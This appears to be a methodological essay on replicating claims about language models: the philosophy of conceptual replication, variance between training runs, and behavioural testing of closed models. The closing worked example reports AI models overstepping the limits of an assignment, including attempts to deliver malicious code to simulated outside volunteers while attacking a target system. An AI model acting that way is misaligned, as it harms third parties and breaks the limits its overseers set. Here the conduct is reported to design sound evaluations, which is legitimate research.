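Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, is sceptical of both kinds of replication. She imagines an experiment in which children hear a fast piece by Mozart in a major key and later do better on an intelligence test. Repeating the experiment can show that the result was not a fluke, but not whether the children benefited from Mozart, the major key or the speed. A researcher who calls this a "Mozart effect" may be making a systematic error that repetition would not remove.

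If a researcher repeats the experiment with another piece by Mozart, Feest thinks that calling it a replication begs the question, because this assumes that both experiments produce the same effect, which nobody knows yet. If both pieces are fast and in a major key, the results could agree for a reason that has nothing to do with Mozart. She prefers to call such work exploration.

Feest's objection is weaker if the researcher says in advance that the two experiments should agree. The experiment then also tests the assumption, since differing results could show it was wrong. Looking for systematic errors also requires some results that recur reliably, so that there is something stable to compare. But the results may still agree by coincidence, and the less likely that is, the more their agreement proves.

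Irvine concludes from this difficulty that designing a good conceptual replication requires a fairly detailed theory of what causes the thing being studied and what effects it has. When researchers lack such a theory, she would treat their attempts as exploratory studies that help to build it. This problem comes up constantly with language models. In the earlier example of a company's mathematics model, outsiders could ask the model to find the first error in a pupil's solution. A person who can solve a problem can usually also spot a mistake in someone else's attempt, but it isn't obvious that the two skills go together in a language model.

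The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed in 2020 to drop the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. In his resampling account, an experiment has four components: the participants or objects it studies, the treatments, the measurements and the setting. Researchers treat some of these as samples from a larger population. An experiment is a replication if it draws new samples from the same populations, and an extension if it changes a population or something the original held fixed. Replications test whether a result is reliable, while extensions test whether it is valid and how widely it applies. Since this account replaces the old distinction, it leaves no reason to ask whether direct or conceptual replication is better.

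Testing the mathematics model on a new set of 1,000 problems written by teachers after the cut-off date would be a replication, and the error-finding test would be an extension. This is clear only because the company said what kind of problem it meant. If it had reported only a score on 1,000 problems, nobody could say which population the problems came from.

Other philosophers dispute Machery's account. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that it differs little from an existing account that classifies replications by their function, and that it is too restrictive about the general conclusions researchers can draw. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, argues that the old distinction is meaningful and calls the new account a misleading "semantic shift". Machery's definition does, however, affect how a field is assessed. Halina (2021), in *Replications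 in Comparative Psychology*, applied it to research on whether other primates understand what others think, and concluded that genuine replications are common in comparative psychology.

Most of these authors could agree that changing an experiment's design provides information that repeating it cannot, but also introduces a new doubt about whether the second experiment is relevant to the claim at all. For claims about language models, these two facts matter more than the choice of word.

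### A numerical illustration

A simple calculation shows how much that doubt matters. The numbers below are invented and do not describe any real test. Suppose outsiders run a new test of a company's claim, and let

- *a* be the probability that the test really bears on the claim;
- *s* be the chance of a positive result if the test bears on the claim and the claim is true;
- *f*₀ be the chance of a positive result if the test bears on the claim and the claim is false;
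- *f* be the chance of a positive result if the test is irrelevant, in which case the truth of the claim makes no difference.

The likelihood ratio tells us how many times more probable a positive result is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = (*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*) ÷ (*a* × *f*₀ + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

The odds that the claim is true after a positive result are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. After a negative result, the calculation is the same but uses the chances of a negative result in the ratio.

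If *s* is 0.8, *f*₀ is 0.05 and *f* is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 when the test certainly bears on the claim. If there is only an even chance that the test bears on the claim, the ratio drops to 0.65 ÷ 0.275, or about 2.4. The table shows how belief in the claim changes for someone who initially thought it as likely to be true as false.

| Probability that the test bears on the claim (*a*) | Likelihood ratio of a success | Probability of the claim after a success | Probability of the claim after a failure |
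|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 94% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 84% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 70% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 58% | 43% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Doubt about a test weakens the evidence from a success as well as from a failure. Critics complain of a double standard, in which researchers use the top row for successes and the bottom row for failures. A single result then either raises belief in the claim from 50 to 94 per cent or leaves it at 50, so no failure can lower it. After two successes and two failures, a researcher who reasoned this way would be 99.6 per cent sure of the claim, compared with 57 per cent for one who used *a* = 0.5 throughout and treated the four tests as independent.

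The double standard can also make a false claim look well supported. With *a* = 0.5, a false claim passes 27.5 per cent of the tests. Ten tests would produce two or three successes on average, and if the failures stayed unpublished, readers would see only the successes. Registering the tests in advance lets readers count the failures.

It is sometimes reasonable to blame the test for a failed replication, but the researcher should still become less confident in the claim. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure of the claim and thinks there is an even chance that the test bears on it. After a failure, the probability that the test was relevant should drop from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of the claim from 90 to 81 per cent.

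Outsiders may not be able to find out whether a test bears on a claim, but they can often make the test less likely to succeed if it is irrelevant. If the pupils' solutions came from a famous textbook, the model might find the errors by remembering the correct versions, and *f* would be high. With fresh solutions it would be lower. If *f* were 0.05 instead of 0.5, with *a* still at 0.5, the likelihood ratio would be 8.5, and a success would raise both the probability of the claim and the probability that the test was relevant to 89 per cent. This partly answers Feest, because agreement that would otherwise be unlikely is evidence that both experiments measure the same thing. However, a failure would be slightly weaker evidence against the claim, leaving its probability at 38 per cent instead of 33.

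### Independence and shared flaws

Further tests help most when they do not depend on the same assumptions. Suppose two outside teams each run a test with the original numbers, so that each test has an even chance of bearing on the claim. If one test's relevance does not depend on the other's, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two successes then give a combined ratio of about 5.6, which raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 85 per cent.

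Suppose both teams took their problems from the same website. If that website was in the training text, both tests are irrelevant to the claim, because the model will pass both or fail both depending on how well it memorized the site. Two successes leave the probability of the claim at 69 per cent, about where it was after the first. More tests with problems from that website would not help.

Irvine considers two measurements independent to the extent that they reach their target by different causal routes, as the observations of Io and of the stars did. She warns that counting the differences between two experiments does not measure their independence. One published scheme compares studies on seven features of their design. A second study could change all seven and still work in much the same way as the first, or change only one and be largely independent of it. A test with new wording,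 new subjects and a new scoring method might still fail for the same reason as the company's test.

Irvine also thinks genuine independence is rare. Researchers who design a second test usually share most of the first team's theoretical assumptions, so agreement between the results is not very surprising. She therefore expects even good conceptual replications to provide only modest support for a theory.

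Tests that are not fully independent can still be useful if researchers know how each is likely to go wrong. Irvine gives an example from research on poverty. One measure counts people whose income is below a threshold. Another counts people who cannot afford their society's customary way of life, and researchers believed that it missed many poor older people. A comparison confirmed this, and once researchers allowed for the error, the two measures identified similar groups. Researchers can therefore check both tests by predicting where they should disagree. In the mathematics example, outsiders might predict that the model will do worse on problems with very large numbers, where arithmetic errors are more likely, but equally well on problems with unfamiliar names.

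### The ranking of the five checks

Conceptual replication is a good test of how general a claim is, because a result that survives many changes is unlikely to be a peculiarity of the original study. Desai and colleagues rank it highest partly because it changes the most parts of a study, but Irvine's warning applies to that reasoning. A direct replication that uses problems from a source the company never saw may be more independent of the original than a new kind of test built from familiar material.

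The ranking also puts answers to different questions on one scale. Desai and colleagues themselves say that reproduction checks whether the original team carried out its experiment correctly, not whether the design was the best way to test the claim. Conceptual replication tests the claim without examining the original experiment. In their example of the brain-scan study, a team found the leak by examining the original analysis. If another team had found signs of suicidal thoughts in brain scans by a different method, the general claim would have gained support, but the reported accuracy of 91 per cent would still have been wrong.

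A successful conceptual replication can support a general claim, such as that a language model can solve new mathematics problems, even when the original training cannot be repeated. It cannot establish the size of a reported effect or confirm the company's explanation of how the model acquired the skill.

Their rule that the higher-level finding should generally take precedence in a conflict is riskier. If an original experiment and several direct replications have made a claim 80 per cent likely, and a conceptual replication with an even chance of bearing on the claim then fails, the probability drops to 66 per cent. Even if the test were certainly relevant, the probability would be 46 per cent, far from a refutation. Whether the new result should prevail depends on the test's quality and relevance, and its place in the hierarchy is a poor guide to either.

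*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) offers an alternative that fits these differences better. It sets out three kinds of replicability and requires all of them. One is technical replicability, without which researchers cannot demonstrate their result. Another is conceptual replicability, which here means that the result holds in every setting the description of the effect covers. Without it, a result may depend on an unnoticed feature of how the data were produced, and disappear when hospitals start using the system.

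Outsiders studying a closed model can often do only a conceptual replication. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 87 per cent of a set of problems, and outsiders find that it solves 80 per cent of similar problems they wrote themselves. This is good evidence that the model can solve problems it has not seen, but it does not explain the company's higher score. The company's problems may have been easier, or some of them may have been in the training text. Somebody would have to search that text to find out.

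## The sample-of-one argument and studies of repeated training runs

Outsiders can write any number of new problems for a closed model, but they have only one model to test. "We have to learn to do science with a sample of one," wrote Risto Miikkulainen, the computer scientist who called each such model a one-off, in a 2024 article that Desai and colleagues quote. How much this limits researchers depends on what they want to know and on how different a second model from the same recipe would be.

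### Miikkulainen's argument

The argument starts from how hard large models are to understand. Anand (2024) says in *Generative AI*, a set of class slides on the article, that older AI programs had explicit mechanisms people could interpret, whereas the new models are too large, interactive and nonlinear to interpret and are as opaque as brains. The new models are also hard to evaluate because they are meant for general performance, which no single task defines, while most older programs were designed for a particular task or dataset. A model may give a wrong answer at first and the right one after more conversation, so a low score does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

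Miikkulainen next argues that training shapes each model as experience shapes a person, and that researchers cannot build the same model several times, though they could do so with a mechanical device. He concludes that they should treat each model as an individual and borrow methods from psychology and cognitive neuroscience.

*One Year After Chat GPT-4, Researcher Reflects on What to Know* (Miikkulainen, 2024), a commentary for general readers, also likens the arrival of generative AI to that of a new human-like species. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, similarly compares these models to mice and fruit flies, because nobody built the models to test a theory of the brain. But a biologist can compare many fruit flies to find out which features vary from one to the next, which is impossible for someone with a single closed model.

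The premise that nobody can rebuild a model is true for outsiders studying a closed model, but not for every developer or for fully open models. The comparison with human experience is also imperfect. People differ partly because they have led different lives, whereas two runs of one recipe use the same text, perhaps in a different order. If separate runs always produced nearly the same model, one would be enough, just as a chemist does not need a hundred samples of pure water to find its boiling point. The argument therefore also has to assume that separate runs differ in ways that matter, which researchers can test by training from the same recipe more than once.

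### Learning from single cases

Psychologists have learned a lot from single patients. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., could form almost no lasting memories of events. But when Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days without remembering that he had practised. One patient was enough to show that a person can lose the ability to remember events and still learn a skill.

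To conclude that the two kinds of memory are separate in everyone, researchers also have to assume that H.M.'s brain was organised like other people's before the operation. Alfonso Caramazza, who defended single-patient research in the 1980s, made this assumption explicit. He thought averaging over a group was worse than studying one patient, since no two patients have exactly the same damage.

For some questions the assumption is safe. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly people forget lists of syllables by testing only himself. In 2015 Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros obtained a similar forgetting curve, again from one person.

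Clinicians also run experiments on individual patients. They measure a patient's behaviour for a while, start a treatment, withdraw it and start it again. If the behaviour changes every time, the treatment is probably the cause, at least for this patient. The method fails when a treatment has lasting effects, because withdrawing it doesn't return the patient to the starting point. Patients also remember earlier tests, get tired and grow older, which can change their behaviour too.

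A language model with fixed weights avoids these problems. As *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, a researcher can clear the conversation after each experiment so that it does not influence the next. The researcher can also use the same model, in the same state, as both the treatment group and the control group, for instance by posing a problem with and without a hint. With an open-weight model, the researcher can even switch off one part in a copy and compare the copy with the intact original, whereas Scoville could not undo his operation. Researchers can do less with a closed model, and its provider can alter or withdraw it at any time.

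However, a thousand copies of one model are not a sample of models, just as a thousand interviews with H.M. would not be a sample of patients. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), which discusses moving tests from brains to language models, explains how the statistics differ from those of a study of people, in which each participant is a new draw from a population and the conclusion is about people the researchers have not tested. A model with fixed weights is a single system, so researchers have to sample something else, such as the concepts they ask about, and their conclusion is then about other concepts of the same kind.

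The model's answers may still vary, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the scores of nine models on mathematics tests, with 20 attempts per model. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was between 5 and 15 percentage points. It was especially high on two tests with only 30 and 40 problems. Researchers can average out this variation by asking the model repeatedly, which takes little compute, but this doesn't average out the effects of chance during training, because every copy of the model has the same weights.

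### Claims about a model, a recipe or language models in general

When the company in the earlier example reports that its model solved 87 per cent of 1,000 mathematics problems, it may mean only that this model will solve about 87 per cent of similar problems. Customers care about this because they will use this model. The claim generalises from a sample of problems but is about only this model, so testing it does not require training a second one.

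The company might instead claim that its recipe works, for example that adding worked solutions to the training text produces models with this skill. A sample of one does limit the evidence for this claim. The same recipe could have produced many other models with different seeds, and the score of the one model the company has seen could be unusually high or low for the recipe.

Some claims about language models in general can be supported by evidence from only one model, even though they also cover models trained with other recipes. For example, a single success proves that some language model can solve new mathematics problems and refutes the claim that none can. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* observes that researchers have mostly tested claims of this kind. Testing a claim about what language models usually do requires many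 models, and the existing ones are not independent because developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, looked for human-like behaviour in populations of models. The models showed typicality effects, as when people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but only for categories common in the training text. Unlike people, they did not tend to reuse the grammar of a recent sentence. Tests of single models generally overestimated the amount of human-like behaviour.

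Research on the inside of a model raises the same issue. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads, the components through which a model takes account of earlier words. In the smallest Pythia model, head 2 of layer 3 attends strongly to words that settle an ambiguity, such as "marinated" before "lamb". The head's number would mean nothing in another run, because the heads in a layer start out interchangeable and chance determines which one does which job. Rivière and Trott repeated part of their analysis on versions of the model trained from other random seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) distinguishes five ways in which such a finding could carry over to another model. For example, a head in the second model might do the same job, or develop at the same stage of training, without being in the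 same place.

People often make claims about a training recipe, or about models in general, with evidence from only one model. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which examines claims about GPT-4, describes a related mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out in 1973. An experimenter chooses some nouns and some verbs, tests many people on them, finds a significant difference and concludes that nouns and verbs differ in general. The number of participants makes the result look solid, but another choice of words might have reversed it. Similarly, a score on 10,000 questions looks solid even if it comes from a single training run.

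### The variance of a result from one run

A short calculation shows how much a single run can reveal about a recipe. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average score of all the models the recipe could produce, and has one of them answer *N* questions. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

variance of the estimate = run variance + question variance ÷ *N*

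The run variance measures how much the models' true abilities differ between runs. The question variance is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of correct answers. If *p* is 70 per cent, the question variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 2,100 squared percentage points.

Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 1 percentage point. With 1,000 questions, the total variance is 1 (from the runs) + 2.1 (from the questions) = 3.1. The standard error, or the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of that, about 1.8 percentage points. If the claim is only about this one model, the run variance is not included.

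| Questions | Standard error for this model (points) | Standard error for the recipe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Asking more questions can make the estimate for this model arbitrarily precise, but the standard error for the recipe never falls below 1 point, because all the questions go to the same model. With 5,000 questions in total, the standard error for the recipe would be 1.2 points if one run answered them all and 0.8 points if five runs each answered a different 1,000.

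Comparing two recipes is even harder because both results contain run variance. With one run of each and unlimited questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points. A company that trained one model with worked solutions and one without would need a gap of nearly 3 points to rule out chance at the usual 95 per cent level.

A single run gives no estimate of the spread between runs, and three runs give only a rough one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that used the same recipe to fine-tune a model with 35 billion weights three times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Until then, the project had compared recipes by assuming that a second run would give the same score. According to the paper, the differences the project had reported were too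 small for its method to resolve.

For a closed model, outsiders therefore have to borrow an estimate of the run spread from models that somebody has trained repeatedly.

### Results that change little between runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends the fully open Pythia family with a public collection of repeated training runs. The team trained each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times with new seeds, which changed the starting weights and the make-up of the batches of text. With the original models, this makes 50 runs.

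Models of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests whatever the seed, except in two runs that went wrong. They also learned at a similar pace, and their scores began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Small programs trained to read grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal numbers did about equally well in every run.

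Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, did something similar with larger models, training ten with 7 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens each and changing only the starting weights. The table gives their results on five tests. The scores are from the end of training, and the other two columns are averages over 21 checkpoints. The last column gives standard errors converted from the paper's 95 per cent intervals.

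| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Spread between runs (points) | Standard error from the questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

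On the two long tests, the spread between runs was less than half a point. It was larger on short tests, but part of it comes from the questions, because even two equally able models will rarely get the same score out of 100. A spread of 1 point between runs therefore seems high for models like these. However, all ten models saw their training text in the same order, and the spread might have been larger if the order had varied too.

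Smaller spreads also appear in models with 3 billion weights. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained their baseline model with three seeds, and its average scores over ten tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 per cent. In the project that fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights, the language and length of the answers were stable, but their accuracy was not.

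When researchers also keep the same seed, repeated runs differ mainly because of rounding and timing on the chips. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports eight such reruns, of models with up to 720 million weights. Each rerun's final validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, was within 0.0029 of the original run's.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less reassuring results. Across eight seeds, models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in accuracy on standard tests, even when the order of the training text stayed the same. But the paper compares architectures whose scores may differ by only a point or two, so a spread that others would call small can hide the difference between them. The results partly agree with those of Madaan and colleagues, since HellaSwag was again among the most stable tests.

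### Results that differ between runs

Two models with the same score can get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each PolyPythia with those of the original run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 62.5 per cent. Two models trained with the same recipe would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

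Agreement is low partly because small models often guess, and their guesses differ. Two models that each answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly would have to agree on at least 90 per cent, because their combined mistakes could cover at most 10 per cent. Better models should therefore agree more often on the same test, though not necessarily on questions hard enough to make them guess.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of PolyPythia models trained with different seeds. At first every model gives all tokens about the same probability. By about step 256 the models have learned how common each token is, and their predictions are very similar. They then start to use context, and their predictions diverge until about step 2,000, even though each model gets better at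 predicting text. After that the larger models slowly become more alike, but the smallest end up about as different as they were at step 2,000.

Agreement between runs also depends on the kind of word. Models trained from different seeds come to make similar predictions for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they end up less alike than they were before training. Much of a model's factual knowledge involves uncommon names and terms, so averages over ordinary text may overstate how similar separate runs are in factual knowledge.

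Occasionally a training run goes wrong. Two of the ten PolyPythias with 410 million weights suddenly became worse at predicting text during training, and their test scores dropped. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual long before that, but the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final scores reliably. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate at this size of anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent.

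Some skills appear in some training runs but not others. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, one good at this and one bad, so an average would describe neither group well. A researcher who trained one model at each size might see the skill appear suddenly or improve smoothly, depending on the seeds.

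### Earlier experiments with BERT

Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen found differences like these in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In an experiment published in 2020, they fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed of the fine-tuning. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but some models labelled every such pair as an implication. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

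Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found the same pattern in several fields and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. For example, models that detect eye disease in photographs scored similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their scores varied much more on images from a new type. The usual test did not show which models would do well on the new camera's images.

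McCoy and colleagues had started every run from the same pretrained model. To study pretraining as well, Thibault Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs in 2022, 25 models pretrained with different seeds. They warned that conclusions drawn from one trained model may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They also devised a statistical method that resamples runs and questions together to estimate the variance due to each.

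### Training methods that seem to help

The claim that a new training method works is a typical claim about a recipe. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues reported that a language model learns more efficiently if it first trains briefly on artificial text made of matching brackets. They thought that the nested brackets prepared the model for the structure of grammar. In their one run with a model of 1 billion weights, the model needed 33 per cent less ordinary text to reach the same level.

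Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tried the method in six European languages with three seeds each. They tested their smallest models on 48 combinations of natural language, bracket text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The brackets helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, the result depended on the seed. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations.

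If the brackets had no effect and each outcome were a coin toss, about 6 of the 48 combinations would show three gains, 6 would show three losses, and 36 would be mixed. In fact, 20 showed three gains, which suggests that the method often helps these small models, though the comparison is rough because several combinations share the same baseline runs. But in nearly half the combinations, a team with one run could have reported either a benefit or a harm.

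Larger models gave steadier results. Besides their baseline, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the version with brackets three times at 3 billion weights, and it gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points on average. Their models saw 21 billion tokens of ordinary text, while those of Riazhskykh and colleagues had fewer than a billion weights and saw about 655 million tokens, so longer training or larger size may have reduced the effect of chance. On a grammar test, however, the bracket method's effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. A researcher with only one seed might have taken either result as evidence about Hu and colleagues' explanation.

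Many teams still train each version once. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text for most of the training. Their model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7 per cent over ten tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for ordinary training. Limited resources allowed them only one run per experiment, though they say the variance should be low. If scores varied by 1 point between repeated runs, a 1-point gain from a single pair of runs would be weak evidence of an improvement.

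But Gao and colleagues also found an improvement at three other model sizes and with two other collections of text. If the method had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of six improvements would be 1 in 64. A team that can do several runs can therefore change something useful each time, such as the model size or the text, instead of only the seed. The team learns whether the effect is real and whether it holds in other conditions, although it cannot tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

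### Repeated runs at frontier scale

There seems to be no public study of repeated training runs at frontier scale. In the studies above, the largest models trained from scratch are the ten from Madaan and colleagues. Training each one took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Training Grok 4 took nearly 57,000 times as many.

Those ten models were also far less capable. They solved 4 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so the spread of their scores is little evidence of how much scores would vary for a model that solves 87 per cent. It is also unclear whether runs become more alike as models grow. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs of larger models agreed more closely, but the only failed runs among the PolyPythias were at the largest size.

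Most of the evidence suggests that a second run of the company's recipe would score close to 87 per cent on a long test, perhaps within a point or two. The fine-tuning results are a reason for caution, because modern models go through several more stages after pretraining and each could add variation. The two models might well fail on different problems. Their behaviour in unusual situations is the hardest to predict, because normal test scores measure little of it. If outsiders found that the model gave dangerous advice in response to one odd request in ten thousand, they would have learned something important about this model, but they could not assume that another model from the same recipe would do it too.

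A released model may also be unusually good, because developers watch their runs, repair those that go wrong, and can choose among several versions of the later stages. If a company trained five versions with a run spread of 1 point and released the best, that model's true ability would on average be about 1.2 points above the typical result for the recipe. Outsiders could not correct for this unless they knew how many versions the company had trained.

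A big organisation could afford to repeat the training of a model more than four times the size of those that Madaan and colleagues trained, such as the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights. Ten runs would cost about $28 million, based on its makers' estimate of the chip time. That is less than 6 per cent of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run.

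## Testing a finished model with new tasks

Anyone with access to a model can give it new tasks, so behavioural testing is the form of conceptual replication that most outsiders can carry out. It suits claims about what one finished model does, but it reveals much less about why training produced the behaviour, or how a model from a second run of the same training would behave.

### Public benchmarks as replications

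Desai and colleagues count MMLU, HELM, Chatbot Arena and public leaderboards as conceptual replications because they assume that developers used other designs, but this is doubtful for some of these tests. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 benchmarks, including MMLU, that developers use while building a model, for example to choose between two collections of training text. If a company chose its training text partly by MMLU scores, MMLU was already part of its design, so a later MMLU test is not a conceptual replication even if someone else runs it.

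The platforms also test different claims. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions, so the test is very different from anything the developer did. But their votes measure which answers people like, and people can like the answers of a model that is bad at mathematics. HELM runs all models through its tests under uniform conditions, so if the developer has already reported results on one of those tests, HELM changes at most the implementation.

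A leaderboard also ranks models without testing a specific claim about them. A ranking can contradict a developer's claim only once somebody has stated the claim and what score would count against it. Suppose a company cites its model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, as evidence that the model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Outsiders could check this claim in several ways.

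| What the outsiders do | What they change | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same games with the company's own code | Only the team | Dependent reproduction |
| Run the same games with code written from the company's description | The code | Independent reproduction |
| Run new games of the same type | The games | Direct replication |
| Show the model records of people playing an invented card game, then ask which moves are legal | The design | Conceptual replication |

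Rerunning the same games can reveal a misreported score or an undisclosed setting, but only the card game tests the claim with a new design.

### A worked example

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes Astra as the company's most aligned model, meaning roughly the one that most reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. Outsiders can test this claim. As evidence, OpenAI reports a new test that gives models very hard or unsolvable tasks and records whether they overstep the limits of the assignment. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

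The outsiders first have to restate the claim so that a test could show it to be false. "Most aligned" is too vague, and the figures of 48 and 0 per cent describe OpenAI's own cases. A testable version would be that Astra goes beyond the authorised target less often than Sol when both are given hard tasks without extra safeguards.

Next they need to name what the claim asserts. Here it is more a disposition than an ability: staying within limits after the permitted methods have failed. A model could also get a good score because it lacks the skill to attack anyone else, or because it solves the task at once and has no reason to look further. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the text of a 2025 lecture, calls designing controls for such alternatives perhaps the most important principle of testing, and one that AI researchers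 largely ignore. She gives the example of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans had been reading people's expressions, because he failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer.

The tasks should be ones the developer did not use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable set, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built for a different purpose. Each of its 100 simulated scenarios gives the model a computer system to break into as an exercise. The model starts with a summary of earlier attempts that failed, so it has no quick solution. The simulated internet also contains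 people outside the exercise, such as volunteers who maintain free software, and the model could attack them to reach its target. Astra is the more capable of the two models, so if it attacked them less often, lack of skill would be an unlikely reason.

The outside testers should decide what would count against the claim before they run anything. AISI records how far a model gets through five stages, from investigating an outsider to attempting to deliver malicious code. All the models often investigated outsiders, which harms nobody. A tester who chose the decisive stage after seeing the results could make some models look better or worse. A reasonable rule would be that the claim fails if Astra attempts delivery more often than Sol by a margin too large to be explained by chance.

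The outsiders should also include some tasks that any working model ought to be able to do. *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, begins with structures as simple as a single object or a cube made of eight blocks. It treats a mistake on these as a defect in the wording of the question, and the leading models made none. For the claim about scope, an easy task might be a target that the model can break into by permitted means. If the model fails at this task, something is probably wrong with the simulation.

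Replications should also vary the wording and setup. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews studies in which trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In another study, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' apparent moral preferences. Using many different scenarios protects against such effects much better than repeating one.

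In AISI's scenarios, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32 per cent of runs and Sol in 7 per cent. AISI appears to have run each model about 300 times, since one of the rates it reports is 0.3 per cent. But runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to calculate as if there were only 100 per model:

standard error of the difference = √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 100 + 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.053

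The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 15 to 35. Researchers should report this interval, along with the exact version of each model and the date, because providers sometimes change closed models. They should also report whether the test separates models by more than its noise. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on a school science test varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 training checkpoints of models with a billion weights. A one-point lead on that test would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. Rates in AISI's scenarios varied much more widely, from 0 to 60 per cent.

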